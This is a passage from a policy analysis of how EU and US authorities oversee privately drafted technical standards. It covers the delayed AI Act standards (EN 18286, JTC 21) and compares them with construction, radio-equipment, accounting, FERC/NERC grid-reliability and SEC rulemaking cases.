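On 19 November 2025, a month after the exceptional measures, the Commission proposed that companies should have to comply with the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. Under that arrangement, a committee member who disliked the duties could have delayed them by drafting slowly.

Legislators instead chose fixed dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for recruitment and the other uses the Act lists, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The European Union published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties were due to begin. Companies had therefore spent months preparing for a deadline they had good reason to think would be postponed.

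Late standards were an important reason for the change, but not the only one. The May draft of the regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) mentions both the delay in preparing standards and a second delay. The European Parliament's research service also names the difficulty of setting up national governance for the Act. The European Commission (2025) presented its original proposal as part of a wider programme to reduce regulatory burdens, which it might have pursued even if JTC 21 had met its deadlines.

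A law can apply before its standards exist. The EU began to apply its duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025, although the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for them by October 2026 and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. For high-risk AI, the EU could have offered guidance and kept the original date of 2 August 2026. But companies would have had no cited standard on any subject by then, which made a long postponement much easier to justify. Legislators would probably have struggled to defend a 16-month delay if most of the standards had been ready.

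There is no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 delayed the work to bring about the postponement. The expertise shortage, the late legal text and the unfamiliar subject could explain the missed deadlines on their own. But if the drafts are late again in 2027, companies may reasonably expect legislators to consider another postponement.

### Why the Commission did not write common specifications

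The Commission could have tried to fill the gap itself after the August 2025 deadline passed. It replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 because it valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society.

The Commission also faced a legal difficulty, because a missed deadline is not enough for it to act under Article 41. It must also expect that no standard will be cited within a reasonable period. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC promised the standards by the end of 2026, which gave the Commission a reason to wait and made it harder to argue that it needed to act.

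The shortage of expertise would have affected the Commission too. A dozen officials can find a vague clause in a draft, but writing a reliable robustness test for medical software requires different expertise. The Commission would probably have needed some of the same people JTC 21 was struggling to recruit. It would also have had to consult an advisory forum and member states, so common specifications might not have been ready by August 2026 either.

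Waiting was therefore defensible, but it weakened the Commission's bargaining position. Drafters had little reason to fear a public rule because the Commission was not planning one and had proposed to postpone the law. In the bargaining models, a reluctant company gains most by holding out under these conditions.

Yet JTC 21 completed EN 18286, the quality management standard, during this period. Companies may have compromised because they wanted the presumption of conformity or expected the law to apply eventually. The standard may also have required little that they strongly opposed. Large companies already run similar management systems, and a requirement to document responsibilities threatens their products less than a strict limit on error rates would.

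### What the published texts show about weakness

EN 18286 is stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 for complying with Article 17 because it starts from the law's requirements and explicitly addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The enquiry draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company can't meet the definition just by satisfying its customers. The consumer organisation ANEC helped to write the standard from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC described it as a stronger safeguard for consumers when announcing its approval. ANEC's involvement is some evidence that companies did not simply write the text for themselves, though the announcement comes from the bodies that produced the standard.

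EN 18286 can't show whether consensus leads to low safety thresholds, because a quality management standard mostly covers how a company organises its work. For example, it can require a provider to have a procedure for testing face recognition without setting a limit on false matches. Such limits belong mainly in the standards on accuracy and risk, which the committee has not finished.

The draft also leaves some important matters outside its binding requirements. Its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights are in an "informative" annex, which companies need not follow to conform. It has no normative references, so companies can conform without applying any other standard, including the one on risk management. This is because the risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft. But it means companies can gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17 before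 there is an agreed European standard for managing the risks themselves.

The Commission's checklist is of limited use for assessing the EN 18286 draft, because it discourages requirements on a company's competence or resources, and the draft has separate sections on both, as one would expect in a management standard. The Commission was right not to reject the draft over these sections, because Article 17 is about how the provider is organised. But officials therefore had to rely more on their own judgment of whether the procedures would protect anyone.

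The draft on bias may become a better test of whether standards are weak. ETUC's description of its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against their own specification of the system. If the final standard covered only that kind of bias, a company could avoid a requirement by changing its specification. A recruitment firm might specify that its software should favour applicants without career breaks, and then treat the resulting disadvantage for many mothers as intended. The standard may also cover other kinds of bias, since the description says only that it "includes" this one, and the drafters were still working on it. Such a clause deserves close attention from the Commission because it could be clear and easy to test but leave out the people the law is meant to protect.

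The public evidence suggests that the Commission has been fairly good at catching vague drafts and standards written for another purpose. It does not yet show how the Commission would deal with a clear but lenient threshold.

### Delay from drafting and delay from oversight

The record of EN 18286 makes it possible to separate some of the time that oversight took from the time that drafting took.

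| Part of the process | Time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First request to publication of the final AI Act | 14 months | Lawmaking |
| Dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 | More than a year, according to one expert | Drafting and oversight |
| End of enquiry to approval | 20 weeks | Drafting and approval by the standards bodies |
| Adoption to citation | About three months | Oversight |

These periods overlap and do not cover the whole process. But the final step, when only the Commission could act, took about three of the 41 months between the first request and citation. The early reviews may have helped keep that step short, because officials already knew the text.

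The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took much longer. Oversight accounts for part of that time, since the committee might have adopted the international standard if the Commission had accepted it. That would have been quicker, but the standard would not have fulfilled Article 17. The cybersecurity rewrite, which followed an objection from the Commission, also added work. But if the objection was sound, the committee would otherwise have published a standard that the Commission would have had to refuse later.

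The order in which the standards arrived is the best evidence that drafting caused most of the delay. Quality management, the subject on which the Commission is known to have rejected a whole alternative, still produced the first finished standard. Work on datasets and bias had not produced a working draft by December 2025, and the risk management group was handling hundreds of requests about its own text. The Commission's comments from February 2025 may have caused some of that work, but no public figures show how much. The committee would have lacked contributions on datasets and started several drafts late even without oversight.

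## How European authorities used the same powers over construction, radio and accounting standards

The Commission has cited only one AI standard, which is too few to judge how it uses its power to refuse citation, but it has held that power over other products for much longer. In construction, it went about three years without citing a new standard, mostly for reasons that had little to do with safety. For radio equipment, it dealt with a weak password rule by adding one condition to the citation. The EU also decides whether private accounting standards take effect, and it has used that power to make one less strict.

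### A cracked building in Dublin

The Commission's checks became stricter after a dispute about crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, a district of Dublin, using stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. The Irish High Court found that the stone did not comply with EN 13242, a CEN standard for aggregates, and Irish Asphalt appealed. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret a standard that a private body had written.

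The Court of Justice ruled in October 2016 that it could interpret EN 13242, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. A private body had drafted the standard, but the Court described it as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission", within limits set by EU legislation. The standard had no legal effect before the Commission published the reference.

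The judgment was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The Court left Irish law to decide what quality of stone the supplier owed the builder, and it did not order the Commission to check every clause of every standard. But if a cited standard is part of EU law, any mistakes in it are too, and the Commission may have to defend them in court.

The Commission reacted cautiously by adopting a formal legal decision for each batch of references from the end of 2018, where it had previously published most references as simple notices. It also hired consultants to check drafts against the law and its own request at several stages. Industry groups call this the HAS system, short for "harmonised standards", and many of their complaints about delay concern these consultants and the decisions that follow.

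### Three years without a new construction standard

The halt was most severe in construction products, an industry of about 430,000 companies with around 600 harmonised standards to keep up to date. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (March 2022) acknowledged that the Commission had not cited a single new standard for these products since early 2019, "despite multiple efforts". The Commission may not have formally refused every text, since drafters may also have held back or reworked standards after a bad assessment, but either way manufacturers were left waiting for up-to-date tests.

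The Commission's reasons were mainly legal. Some drafts contradicted the 2011 Construction Products Regulation, and others went beyond what the Commission had asked for. The regulation's unusual design helps explain why this happened so often. It mostly sets rules for describing how products perform, such as how a panel reacts to fire or how well a window keeps out noise, and sets hardly any requirements for the products themselves. National governments decide how much fire resistance or sound insulation a building needs.

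Unlike most harmonised standards, a construction standard also becomes binding once the Commission has cited it. Manufacturers must then use it, and member states may not demand extra marks, certificates or tests for the products it covers. The Commission therefore had good reason to read these texts closely, because an error in one would bind a whole industry and 27 governments.

Suppose CEN writes a standard for floor tiles that sets a minimum slip resistance. Under the law, the standard was meant to provide a common way to measure slipperiness, so that each country could choose its own minimum for hospitals or swimming pools. The clause would exceed the drafters' authority, so the Commission would be right to refuse it, but the refusal would remove a safety requirement. A veto on legal grounds can make a standard stricter, weaker or neither, so the number of refused standards is a poor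 measure of how well an authority protects the public.

Construction standards had safety gaps. The European Commission found that drafters often hid safety requirements in the "description" of a product, where they might not cover dangers in the product itself. Its examples include an escape door lock that fails to open and a fire detector that short-circuits and starts a fire. The Commission traced much of this problem to the law, which gave standards no proper way to set safety requirements for products. It could not fix that flaw in the law by refusing draft standards. No one can say how much harm the gaps caused, because hardly any data exist on accidents involving construction products.

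After a refusal, the old standard usually stayed in force. An outdated test method suited almost nobody, unlike the fallbacks in the bargaining examples. The Commission had no lawful new text, governments lacked the information they needed for their building rules, and companies, especially small ones, paid for tests that no longer matched their products. Manufacturers could ask for an individual European Technical Assessment instead, but that route was meant for products that no standard fully covered, and it came under strain as more companies used it.

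If the fallback was bad for everyone, the drafters should have wanted to deliver a text the Commission could accept. The legal framework seems to have held them back more than a wish for laxer rules did. Many of the Commission's requests dated from the 1990s, under an earlier law, so a committee could follow its request faithfully and still produce a text that conflicted with the 2011 regulation, which companies could not fix by making concessions.

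Legislators eventually changed the law through Regulation (EU) 2024/3110, which has mostly applied since January 2026. It lets the Commission set requirements for products themselves, including safety requirements, and ask for standards to support them. The Commission can also write technical specifications for construction products if the standards bodies deliver late or deliver something inadequate, a fallback it lacked during the halt. The change will take a long time to reach every product because the Commission is replacing the old standards one product family at a time. Some provisions of the 2011 regulation stay in force until 2040.

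### How the Commission repaired a password clause

The Commission had an easier fault to deal with in EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as routers, baby monitors and fitness trackers. EU rules from 2022 require many such devices to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against payment fraud. The rules were due to apply in August 2024, but the Commission delayed them for a year because the standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18031 in August 2024 in three parts, one for each duty.

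The standards set rules for passwords but allowed users to have none. Someone could therefore leave a baby monitor open to anyone who found it on the network, and the manufacturer would still be presumed to have met the law's security requirements. The clause was lawful in form and easy to test, but it was weak because it required too little.

On 30 January 2025 the Commission cited all three parts with restrictions. The standards give no presumption of conformity on the relevant requirement if a product allows the user "not to set and use any password". Under the other two restrictions, toys and childcare equipment need adequate access controls for parents, and the standard's listed methods for securing software updates are not enough for the presumption when a device handles money.

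The restriction did not change the text of EN 18031. A manufacturer can still follow the password clause as CEN and CENELEC wrote it and sell a device that works without a password. But under the radio equipment law it must then show in another way that the device is secure and pay an outside assessor, while a competitor whose device requires a password can check its own compliance. Requiring a password is clearly cheaper for most consumer products, so the restriction probably had nearly as much effect as a new clause would have.

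Restricting the citation was also faster than sending the standards back, which would have required the drafters to agree on new wording, consult on it and vote again. If the Commission had sent them back, companies would very likely have reached 1 August 2025, when the security rules were due to apply, without any cited standard. By restricting the citation, the Commission gave companies six months to adapt to rules that were mostly settled.

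The restriction may have undone a compromise between clauses, which is the usual risk of approving a standard selectively. It also came very close to amending the standard, because the Commission attached a condition with much the same effect as adding "the user must set a password".

The same method may be harder to use on AI standards. The password problem lay in a couple of clauses, and one sentence could describe the products that should lose the presumption of conformity. But suppose a standard for face recognition tolerates too many false matches throughout its tests. The Commission could set a lower maximum error rate and withhold the presumption from systems that exceed it, but that would be a technical decision, and the Commission has told the Ombudsman that such decisions belong to the drafters. It could instead exclude the accuracy clauses from the presumption, but companies would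 then have only the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, with no number to meet.

The consequences of departing from a standard also matter. A radio manufacturer that departs from EN 18031 must pay an assessor, but the AI Act lets providers of recruitment software check their own systems with or without a cited standard. Such a provider would still lose some legal certainty if a clause were restricted, but it might well accept that risk to avoid an expensive test.

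### An accounting standard that the EU loosened

In construction and radio, officials were at least trying to hold private drafters to the law. In accounting, some of the pressure was for less strict standards. A strict accounting standard here means one that makes a company reveal its losses promptly. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the standards that listed companies in the EU have used for their consolidated accounts since 2005. Each standard takes effect in the EU only after the Commission adopts it, with a committee of member states involved.

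The accounting standard IAS 39 covered financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. It required companies to record many of them at fair value, roughly their market price that day, instead of the price the company had paid. Banks, particularly in France, complained that this would make their profits fluctuate for reasons that had little to do with their business. In November 2004 the EU adopted IAS 39 but left out some of its provisions. Accountants call these omissions "carve-outs".

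One of the EU's changes to the accounting standard IAS 39 removed limits on how banks could account for hedging, which means using one contract to offset the risk of another. A bank's customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but most leave the money there for years. The bank lends it out at fixed rates and buys derivatives to protect itself against changes in interest rates. IAS 39 required the bank to report every change in the value of those derivatives but restricted how far it could set the deposits against them. Under the EU version, the bank could match the two more freely and report steadier profits. The IASB and the banks disagreed about whether those profits were also more accurate.

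The other carve-out is harder to classify as loosening. The IASB had given companies a wide option to record their own debts at fair value. A company in trouble could then report a gain, because its bonds fall in price when investors doubt that it will repay them. Bank supervisors and the European Central Bank disliked the option, and the EU left it out for liabilities. The IASB narrowed it in 2005, and the EU then adopted the revised text but kept the hedging carve-out. The exchange over fair value worked much like a successful remand and arguably improved the standard.

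Prices for many bonds collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and banks that held them for trading had to report the losses. American rules allowed companies, in rare circumstances, to move such assets into a category where their reported value did not follow market prices, but IAS 39 did not allow this. In October 2008, European finance ministers demanded the same treatment for their banks, and the Commission was ready to remove the relevant paragraphs of IAS 39 itself if the IASB would not act.

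The IASB gave way on 13 October. It skipped its usual public consultation and let companies move certain assets out of the fair-value category, backdated to as early as 1 July. The EU adopted the change two days later. Deutsche Bank used the new option, which improved its third-quarter pre-tax result by €845 million. It reported a profit of €93 million instead of a loss of about €750 million.

The change was reasonable to defend because, when hardly anyone is buying, the last price may come from a desperate seller and be a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay. European banks also fairly complained that they faced a stricter rule than their American competitors. But investors could no longer see bank losses clearly when they most needed to, and they had no chance to object to the change. The IASB did at least require companies to disclose what they had moved, a requirement it could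 not have counted on if the Commission had simply removed the paragraphs.

In the bargaining models, an authority can want a laxer rule than the drafters do. Here the drafters loosened the text themselves, which let them keep some control over it. Officials completed this citation in two days, though an ordinary one takes them more than a year. A government that fears its AI companies are falling behind could put similar pressure on a standards body and make a similar argument about foreign competitors.

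### How long citation takes

CEN and CENELEC reported that in 2023 the Commission took an average of 393 days, or about 13 months, to cite a standard after they offered it for citation. This wait begins after the drafters have finished, and it varies a great deal between standards.

| Standards | Time from publication or offer to citation |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management for AI | About 3 months |
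| EN 18031, cybersecurity of radio equipment | About 5 months |
| Average for 2023 | 393 days |
| New construction standards | None cited between early 2019 and March 2022 |

The two quickest were new standards that companies needed for a law with a deadline, and Commission officials had followed the AI standard closely while JTC 21 wrote it. An ordinary revision of an older standard may wait longer because nobody in the Commission treats it as urgent.

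The final wait for citation is still a modest part of the total time. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) puts the average for a requested standard at six years, including three for drafting and consensus-building. If the 2023 figure is typical, the wait for citation takes up a little more than one of the other three years. The rest presumably goes on preparing the request, starting the work, and the formal steps around enquiry and approval. However, the two figures come from different sources and may not be directly comparable.

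The evaluation lists several causes of delay, including procedural hurdles, poor coordination and a growing number of laws that depend on standards. It also cites "recurrent quality issues in draft standards", combined with the checks that the Commission introduced after the court rulings. These last two causes are difficult to separate. If a consultant finds a vague clause and the committee spends four months rewriting it, the industry can attribute the delay to the checks and the Commission can attribute it to bad drafting.

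A lack of competition may also contribute to delays. Under the 2012 regulation, the Commission can send its requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The evaluation found that these bodies may therefore lack a reason to work faster, and that the Commission has few alternatives when they are late. Most of the harmonised standards now cited are more than five years old, which is a long time in cybersecurity and especially in AI.

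### Industry's complaint and the case for the checks

German industry has been especially critical. ZVEI's *Positionspapier zum Umgang mit hEN* (2026), from the association of electrical and digital manufacturers, says the Commission increasingly publishes references late or not at all, as a direct result of the *James Elliott* judgment. Manufacturers and the authorities that inspect their products are then unsure which edition of a standard counts. *Stärkung und Weiterentwicklung des europäische Normungssystems* (2026), from the industry federation BDI, calls for binding time limits for every stage up to citation and a single Commission office to coordinate the work. Another German industry position paper, *Revision der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012 zur europäischen Normung*, calls the current system of checks unworkable in practice.

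These groups represent companies that gain from quick citation, but some of the delays they describe also harm safety. If engineers discover a new way to break into a device and CEN tightens the test, a manufacturer can keep claiming the presumption of conformity under the older, weaker edition until the Commission cites the new one.

Some faults that delay citation also look trivial. A well-known example is a reference to another standard without its date. The Commission has a sound reason to insist on the date, because an undated reference normally points to the latest edition. A committee could therefore change a legal requirement in the first standard by revising the second, without asking anyone. Even so, a year's delay over a missing date would be hard to defend, since adding one takes a moment.

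The main argument for checking standards is that citing one shifts the burden of proof to inspectors. If nobody had read EN 18031 closely, inspectors would have had to prove that a baby monitor with no password was insecure. The European Commission concluded that the new steps were necessary, even though they had made the process more burdensome and less efficient. That conclusion deserves some caution because the Commission was evaluating its own work, and it acknowledged that solid data on costs were scarce.

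Neither side has published how many of the delayed standards had a fault that could have hurt someone, though that figure would help most. The faults in construction standards were mainly legal, while the important one in radio equipment concerned security and took about five months to deal with. If most refusals elsewhere resemble the construction cases, the Commission could save much time by settling legal form earlier, perhaps when it writes the request, and keeping its specialists for the substance. Time limits on the Commission would help prevent neglect, but ratification would become a formality if a limit forced it to cite standards it had not finished reading.

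### What the October 2026 proposal would change

The regulation that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 is mainly meant to speed up the development of standards. The Commission expects all the measures together to cut development time from six years to four, according to its press text, which the Spanish news site murcia.com carried as *La Comisión adopta una propuesta para acelerar el desarrollo de normas* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the savings at €300 million a year.

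The Commission probably cannot save the two years it has promised by speeding up its own approvals alone. Even if it cited every standard on the day it arrived, it would save only about 13 months. The rest would have to come from drafting or the steps before it. The press text mentions clearer deadlines for developing the standards that the Commission requests, but none for the Commission's checks, where BDI most wants them.

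JTC 21 has already missed two deadlines with little consequence, so a clearer date alone will not achieve much. The proposal tries to add consequences by clarifying when the Commission may adopt common specifications.

Critics fear that common specifications will become a second system alongside the existing one. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from three small-business groups, calls for using them strictly as a last resort. KAN, a German workplace safety body that includes both employers and unions, also published a critical assessment in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Kommerskollegium points to an unresolved copyright question, which could cause difficulty if officials want to borrow text that a standards body owns.

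The rules may also overlap. A separate bill, Omnibus IV, would allow common specifications under several existing product laws, including those on machinery and batteries. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records a provisional agreement on the bill in May. Its procedure differs from the one in the new regulation, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technology. Having two procedures for the same tool would give opponents of a common specification another ground for challenging it.

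The Commission could turn to standards bodies other than the three European ones, which is perhaps the largest change. EUbusiness reports that it could do so where needs are urgent or highly specialised. Many of the best-known software standards already come from organisations outside the official system, so the Commission might find people who can write a robustness test that JTC 21 cannot. It would also gain some bargaining power, because CEN and CENELEC could lose work if they were late.

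But companies could also take advantage of the choice of standards body, much as they pick friendly ones in Chiao, Lerner and Tirole's theory. If a company can persuade officials that its preferred body is faster, it may write the standard among allies. According to the ΕΕΛΛΑΚ article, relevant groups are expected to be involved from the start, and the proposal would require the new bodies to be open too. A consumer organisation with one AI specialist would still have to follow work at several bodies at once.

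The Commission also wants to let companies rely on interim results while a full standard is still being developed. Small manufacturers could then get legal certainty a year or two earlier, which SMEunited, one of the three small-business groups, welcomes. But CEN can already publish technical specifications with less consultation than a full standard needs. If one of these counted as an interim result and gave companies the presumption of conformity, those content with it would have little reason to agree on anything stricter. The Commission could reduce that risk by giving the interim text an expiry date.

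The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of the interested parties that help develop each standard. The list could settle an argument like the one over JTC 21 only if it named participants' employers and consultants' clients. The Commission would also create free public repositories of standards written under EU law, in line with the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling.

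The small-business groups worry that the money to replace lost sales will come from the budget that pays for their experts to attend meetings. They also read the proposal as funding their work only on standards that the Commission has requested, although much of what later becomes European law starts in international committees. If they are right, the reform could make it harder for smaller interests to influence standards, even as it makes the finished texts easier for the public to read.

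## How United States regulators approve, return and rewrite private rules

US federal agencies can rewrite private rules in securities trading and horse racing, but not in electricity. Electricity is still the closest parallel to AI safety standards because companies draft and vote on technical rules they must then follow, and their votes and comments are public.

### Orders that only the industry can carry out

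On 14 August 2003, a blackout that started in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry already had reliability standards from a private body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but companies could ignore them without penalty. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. NERC still writes the standards, and they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

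FERC may approve a standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition, as FERC explained in an order on one of NERC's filings. If a standard falls short, FERC remands it. FERC may also order NERC to submit a new standard, or a change to an existing one, that addresses a specific matter. NERC may not decline such an order, so this power goes further than any the European Commission has over CEN and CENELEC, which may decline its requests.

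FERC often approves a standard and orders changes to it at the same time. In its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, for example, FERC proposed to do both with a standard on relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. A relay set too sensitively can disconnect a line that is only carrying a heavy load. The load then moves to neighbouring lines, whose relays may disconnect them too.

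A detailed enough order from FERC comes close to writing the standard. FERC responds that it may suggest a particular solution, but NERC may propose a different one that addresses the problem equally well. NERC therefore keeps control of the wording and some control of the method, but in principle it does not decide whether to act.

### A test for weak compromises

In Order 672, issued in 2006 before it had reviewed any standards, FERC set out how it would judge NERC's proposals. NERC's *FERC’s Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards (from Order 672)* reproduces the relevant paragraphs. A standard must not simply reflect a compromise based on the least effective practice in North America, the "lowest common denominator", if that practice does not adequately protect the grid. FERC said it would "not hesitate to remand" such a standard.

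A standard fails the test only if it adopts the least effective industry practice and also fails to keep the power supply reliable. Suppose most power companies trim the trees under their lines every three years, while one does so every ten, and the drafters settle on ten because everyone can accept it. That is the least effective practice, but the standard would fail only if FERC were also convinced that trimming every ten years lets branches reach the wires. FERC does not require best practice, only that a standard achieve its goal effectively and efficiently.

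Drafters may consider a standard's cost and the size of the companies, but they may not accept less than excellence solely to spare companies a reasonable expense. Even a small company must pay to comply with every standard that applies to it. Under other criteria, a standard should make clear who must do what and include an objective measure of compliance.

FERC also refused to presume that a standard was good enough because NERC had followed a certified consensus procedure. But it warned companies that chose to stay out of the drafting not to expect much sympathy if they complained afterwards. A good procedure therefore counts in a standard's favour but does not replace a review of its content.

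These criteria give FERC clear grounds for rejecting a weak standard. But someone still has to show that a practice is inadequate, which takes engineers and data. The phrase "adequately protect" also leaves as much room for judgment as the AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy, and the criteria don't cover what FERC should do when a standard is inadequate but the alternative is worse.

### Approving 56 standards that needed significant work

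FERC faced that choice almost at once, when NERC submitted 107 standards, many of them adapted from its old voluntary ones. In Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. It also told NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of the approved standards. FERC therefore approved only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, without ordering significant improvements.

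In Order 693, FERC (2007) could have remanded the 56 standards, but a remanded standard binds nobody, and four years after the 2003 blackout the country still had no mandatory rules. Approving the standards gave FERC something to enforce that summer. The decision was sensible, and probably the only one Congress would have tolerated.

Approval also changed what happened if the industry could not agree on a new text. Before approval, a company that wanted any enforceable rules had a reason to accept a stricter text. Afterwards, the approved standard stayed in force until the industry agreed on a replacement. Suppose FERC approves a standard at strictness 3 and orders NERC to raise it to 6. A company that prefers 3 can vote against every new draft and keep the standard it prefers. The order legally requires NERC to act, but it does not change how NERC's members want to vote.

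### How a third of the voters could block an order

Those votes mattered because NERC's own rules let a draft standard reach its board only if it won two-thirds of an industry ballot. NERC weights the votes by sector so that the largest group of companies cannot outvote the rest. If just over a third voted against a draft that did what FERC had ordered, the draft went neither to the board nor to FERC. FERC said the voters could therefore "delay or prevent" NERC from meeting its legal obligation. FERC could not remand a standard it had never received, and it had no power to write one.

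FERC could in theory have punished NERC or withdrawn its certification, but the threat was not very credible because no other organisation was ready to take over. In March 2010 FERC instead ordered NERC to change its procedures.

A change that FERC orders can fail because of other content in the same document. That July, NERC asked its members to approve a batch of changes that FERC had ordered three years earlier. One concerned BAL-005, a standard on the reserves that keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. FERC wanted the standard to have a neutral title and to let large customers who cut their consumption count as a reserve, alongside power stations. According to NERC's *Initial Ballot Results* (2010), the revised standard won 54.82 per cent, and NERC withdrew it from the ballot. The power company FirstEnergy had objected to a separate matter, the cost of installing control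 equipment at every substation.

NERC eventually solved this with rule 321, which lets its board take over when members have voted down a standard that would adequately address one of FERC's orders. The board, made up of independent trustees rather than company delegates, can send the draft back for a public technical conference, quick revisions and another ballot, in which 60 per cent is enough. If this process seems bound to fail, another provision lets the board proceed without winning a ballot.

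The rule did not clear the backlog. In 2013, more than 150 of FERC's orders for changes were still outstanding, according to FERC's *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards*. That figure overstates industry resistance, since NERC had limited staff and had to put urgent work first. FERC withdrew 41 of the orders, expecting little or no effect on reliability. Some of its demands were evidently not worth meeting, and a slow committee may have spared companies the cost. But FERC chose which orders to withdraw, and it kept the rest.

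### The ride-through standard of 2024

Solar and battery plants, and most modern wind farms, connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output into the alternating current the grid uses. A short circuit on the grid can disturb the voltage for a fraction of a second. An inverter may shut down in response to protect itself, and if many do so at once, a minor fault causes a large loss of power. During a California wildfire in August 2016, about 1,200 megawatts of solar power was lost this way, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Engineers call staying connected through a disturbance "ride-through".

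In October 2023, FERC issued Order 901, which required NERC to write standards for such plants in stages up to November 2026. The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, was due on 4 November 2024. NERC had already been working on the subject since 2020.

Members still voted the standard down repeatedly. The ballot on the third draft closed on 12 August 2024 with 52.89 per cent in favour, and the plan for phasing it in got 60.04 per cent, according to slides from a NERC webinar. Both needed two-thirds. Three days later the board invoked rule 321. NERC said the failed ballots had raised doubts about whether it could meet FERC's deadline.

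NERC still had to win over some opponents, because the third draft had fallen seven points short even of the lower threshold of 60 per cent. It held the technical conference in September and planned to clarify what a plant had to do to "ride through" a disturbance. It also planned to align the standard's limits, where necessary, with what equipment manufacturers' current designs could do, for existing plants as well as new ones.

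There are arguments for the second change, although a standard that requires only what manufacturers already sell may not improve anything. Plant owners can't install equipment that nobody makes, and many of the failures came from inverters whose settings were more cautious than the hardware required. A standard can fix those settings without requiring new designs.

The comments on the fourth draft, which NERC (2024) published with each organisation's name, also suggest that the limits were not relaxed very much. NB Power, a Canadian utility, found the draft broadly in line with IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard written by engineers for new plants of this kind. It complained that a footnote seemed to forbid a very brief type of shutdown that the IEEE standard allows, so the binding text may have been stricter on that point.

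Older plants got more relief, and some can claim exemptions. Judging by headlines in the trade publication RTO Insider, most of the later arguments were about how the exemptions would work. How much this reduces safety depends on how many plants claim exemptions and how large those plants are.

NERC filed the standard on 4 November 2024, the day it was due and less than 12 weeks after the board had stepped in. Some companies complained that the rushed procedure had prevented full participation and left no time to deal with comments from the conference. NERC disagreed, saying it had followed its approved process throughout. FERC proposed to approve the standard in December and gave its final approval the following July (FERC, 2025).

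NERC's standard took 21 months from order to approval, including nearly nine after NERC had finished its work. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to citation. The comparison favors NERC, which had a head start and an IEEE text to draw on, while JTC 21 had to wait for legislators to finish the AI Act. But in August 2024 NERC's drafters were close to a deadline without agreement, much as JTC 21 was a year later. NERC had a fixed procedure for that situation, known to everyone in advance, whereas CEN and CENELEC had to improvise exceptional measures after their deadline had passed.

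NERC's board soon needed rule 321 again. In June 2024 FERC approved a standard on preparing power stations for extreme cold, but ordered a revised version by 27 March 2025. The revised draft won 44.54 per cent approval, two points more than in the previous ballot. NERC described this as far from the required 67 per cent, and the board used the rule's stronger provision, which does not depend on another ballot. If the board uses this provision routinely, opponents will have less reason to negotiate, and FERC will get its standards more from NERC's board and staff than from an industry consensus.

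The board can use the override only for matters that FERC has already identified and ordered NERC to address. If the drafters leave out a danger that FERC's engineers have not noticed, the ordinary two-thirds rule applies and the board cannot use the override.

### A regulator that can edit the text

The securities regulator does not face FERC's difficulty, at least on paper. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes rules for American stockbrokers, and the exchanges write their own. All of them submit their rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty based their model of self-regulation under oversight on this relationship.

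The SEC has 45 days after publishing a private body's proposed rule to approve it, disapprove it or open a fuller review, and may extend this to 90 days. A fuller review must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Many routine changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as the private body files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

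A deadline of this kind prevents the long waits that European manufacturers complain about, but it also lets rules take effect when the regulator neglects to review them. If the SEC were understaffed, it would let weak rules through, whereas understaffing at the European Commission leaves good standards without legal effect. Automatic approval would be more dangerous than delay for AI, because officials struggle to find people who can judge a robustness test.

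The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with securities law, even if it would have preferred a different one. But after public notice, it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the private rulebook on its own initiative, so a stockbrokers' committee can't keep a weak rule in place by refusing to change it.

The SEC seems to use this power very rarely. Federal regulations list four rules that it wrote into private rulebooks this way, all between 1975 and 1989. With one of them, in 1988, the SEC tried to stop exchanges from listing companies that took voting rights away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the rule down two years later because it regulated how companies govern themselves, which the court considered beyond the SEC's power. The exchanges adopted similar rules themselves in 1994, after the SEC's chairman pressed them to.

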